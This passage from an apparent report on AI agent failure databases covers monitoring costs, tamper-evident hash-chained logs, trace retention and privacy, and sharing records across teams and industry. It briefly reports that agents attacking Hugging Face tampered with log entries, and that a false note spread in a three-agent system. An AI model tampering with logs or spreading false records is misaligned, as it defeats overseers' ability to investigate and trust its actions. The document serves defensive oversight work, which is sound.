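Running a light automatic check before a thorough one also saves money. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the extra computing cost of a safety filter from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough one only on what the first flagged. The roughly $400,000 of model credits in the Hugging Face investigation suggests that having a strong model read everything can be costly. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

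For some risky tasks, restricting what agents can do is cheaper than paying someone to review what they did. If the shop's software blocks every deletion that a person has not approved, nobody needs to read alarms about unapproved deletions. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits are useful but point out that they work only for failures somebody has predicted, so the shop would still need to read some traces.

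### Logs that agents cannot change

A failure database depends on accurate traces, but some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with log entries. The harness, or a separate program between the agents and their tools, should therefore write the log and immediately send each entry to storage that the agents have no password for. An agent that controls its own computer could then still stop new entries, but it could not alter those already sent.

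The storage should also reveal changes by people, who may have more reason than an agent to remove an embarrassing line. A common method uses hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. The log stores with each entry *i* a hash of that entry and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If somebody later edits entry 50, its hash and all the hashes after it no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside the team, such as an auditor. If the log still matches that hash, nobody has changed the entries it covers since it was sent, though they may have been incomplete or false when the software wrote them.

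Computers' clocks drift apart, so every machine should set its clock from the same source. Even then, a difference of two seconds can reverse the apparent order of two quick steps. If the sender and recipient both log a number for each message, investigators can still match its sending to its receipt and put them in order, because an agent can't receive a message before another has sent it. The log should also record the exact model version that the provider reports with each answer, rather than a general product name. Ezell and colleagues add runtime settings such as the random seed, which investigators need to repeat a run.

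Traces can contain passwords and customers' letters, so a thief could learn more from the failure database than from many of the systems it describes. Most staff need only the six answers. The few who investigate failures should have access to the traces, and the software should log each time they open one. Agents may use lessons from the database, but a person should approve each one first, or a false note could spread as one did in the three-agent system.

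### Personal data and retention

Storing traces is cheap, but privacy gives a company a reason to delete them. A trace of the shop's refund task may include the names, orders and complaints of customers who never expected an engineer to read them. But if the company deletes the trace, an engineer can't investigate a complaint that arrives later.

The model's provider may also hold a copy, under rules that changed several times in 2026. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and it omits customer content from them only for customers it has approved. In June, Anthropic required at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, followed by deletion unless a safety investigation or legal duty prevented it.

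Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI began testing a system that would look for signs of misuse without keeping business customers' data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* then reported that Anthropic had reversed its requirement after large customers complained. But Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which also covers the later 5.2 models, still lists the 30-day retention rule and allows exceptions only with Anthropic's express authorisation. The reversal therefore seems to have created exceptions without abolishing the rule.

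Companies that reach a model through a cloud service also have to check that service's settings. AWS says that turning off storage with "store=false" on its Bedrock service does not guarantee zero retention. With some models, data is still kept for safety review, and the customer can't retrieve it through the usual request. Customers who need a guarantee have to set the retention mode to "none". To use some models, they also have to share data with the model's developer.

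The provider's copy of the traces carries most of the privacy risk but is of little use for a failure database. The provider keeps it to detect misuse, and the customer may be unable to read it. A company should therefore keep its own traces for as long as it expects to need them, regardless of how long the provider keeps its copy. If the company has a zero-retention agreement with the provider, its own log may be the only one.

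Redacting personal details reduces the privacy risk but can also remove evidence of what caused the failure. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong Maria Schmidt. If software replaces every name with "[NAME]", the record will no longer show that there were two customers. Replacing the names with "Customer A" and "Customer B" keeps the two distinct. The record is still not anonymous, because the time and details of an agent's activity can help someone identify the user, as NIST also notes.

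Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period, and keeping them longer if investigators need them or if the agents do risky work, such as helping with financial decisions or buying things from users' accounts. The shop might delete ordinary traces after 60 days, keep traces of irreversible tasks for a year, and keep the trace of a recorded failure until it retires the entry. A hiring team would need to keep its logs for at least the six months that EU law will require.

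A customer's right to have personal data deleted also seems to conflict with a log that nobody may change. One solution is to encrypt each trace with its own key and calculate the hashes from the encrypted text. When the shop destroys the key, the trace becomes unreadable but the hashes still match. This works only if nobody has made an unencrypted copy, for example by pasting part of the trace into the failure record.

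### One team, one company or a whole industry

Organisations can keep failure records at three levels, and each wider level adds costs to the ones below it.

| | One team's log | Company-wide register | Industry exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Reading traces and repairing faults | The same in every team, plus common fields and someone to merge entries | The same in every company, plus redaction, legal checks and a neutral body's staff |
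| Comparability | Good over time, if the detector stays the same | Good between teams that define and count failures alike | Poor, because companies notice and define failures differently |
| Confidentiality | Full traces stay with people who already see the data | Other departments can read the records, so traces need tighter access | Traces stay at home, but unusual details may identify a company |
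| Who benefits | The team and its users | Other teams with the same tools, and new staff | Companies that share a product or design, including those that report nothing |

A single team can start a failure database with little more than a folder and a few hours a week, and it understands its own entries. But it will have trouble recognising a fault in a tool it shares with other teams. If ten teams each see the same harness fault once a month, each may treat it as bad luck, whereas a shared register would show ten cases a month. AWS warns against storing lessons where other teams can't find them.

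Microsoft's register, an example of the second level, let Chen and colleagues compare generative AI services with other services, because both were in one database with the same severity levels and the same fields for causes and repairs. They found that generative AI incidents took longer to resolve, averaging 1.12 time units against 0.65 for the other services. Company policy prevented them from publishing the actual times or the length of a unit, so other companies know the ratio but have little to compare their own times with.

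An industry exchange has to overcome this reluctance, along with the legal and commercial reasons for staying silent. According to NIST, privacy promises to business customers can prevent a company from sharing logs even when it wants to, and there is confusion about where to report a model's misbehaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

The exchange would also need staff. Suppose 500 companies each send two reports a week, which is about half as many reports in total as NASA receives from aviation. If an analyst spends an hour on each report to check it, merge duplicates and remove identifying details, the work would take 25 full-time analysts. The companies would have to agree on who pays the analysts, and a company would have less reason to volunteer the more failures it had to report.

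Companies could make later sharing easier by leaving customers' names out of the six answers from the start and storing the trace separately. Srikumar and Nguyen want a common trace format for the industry, with rules on privacy, access and retention, but they expect it to take time and advise companies not to wait for it.
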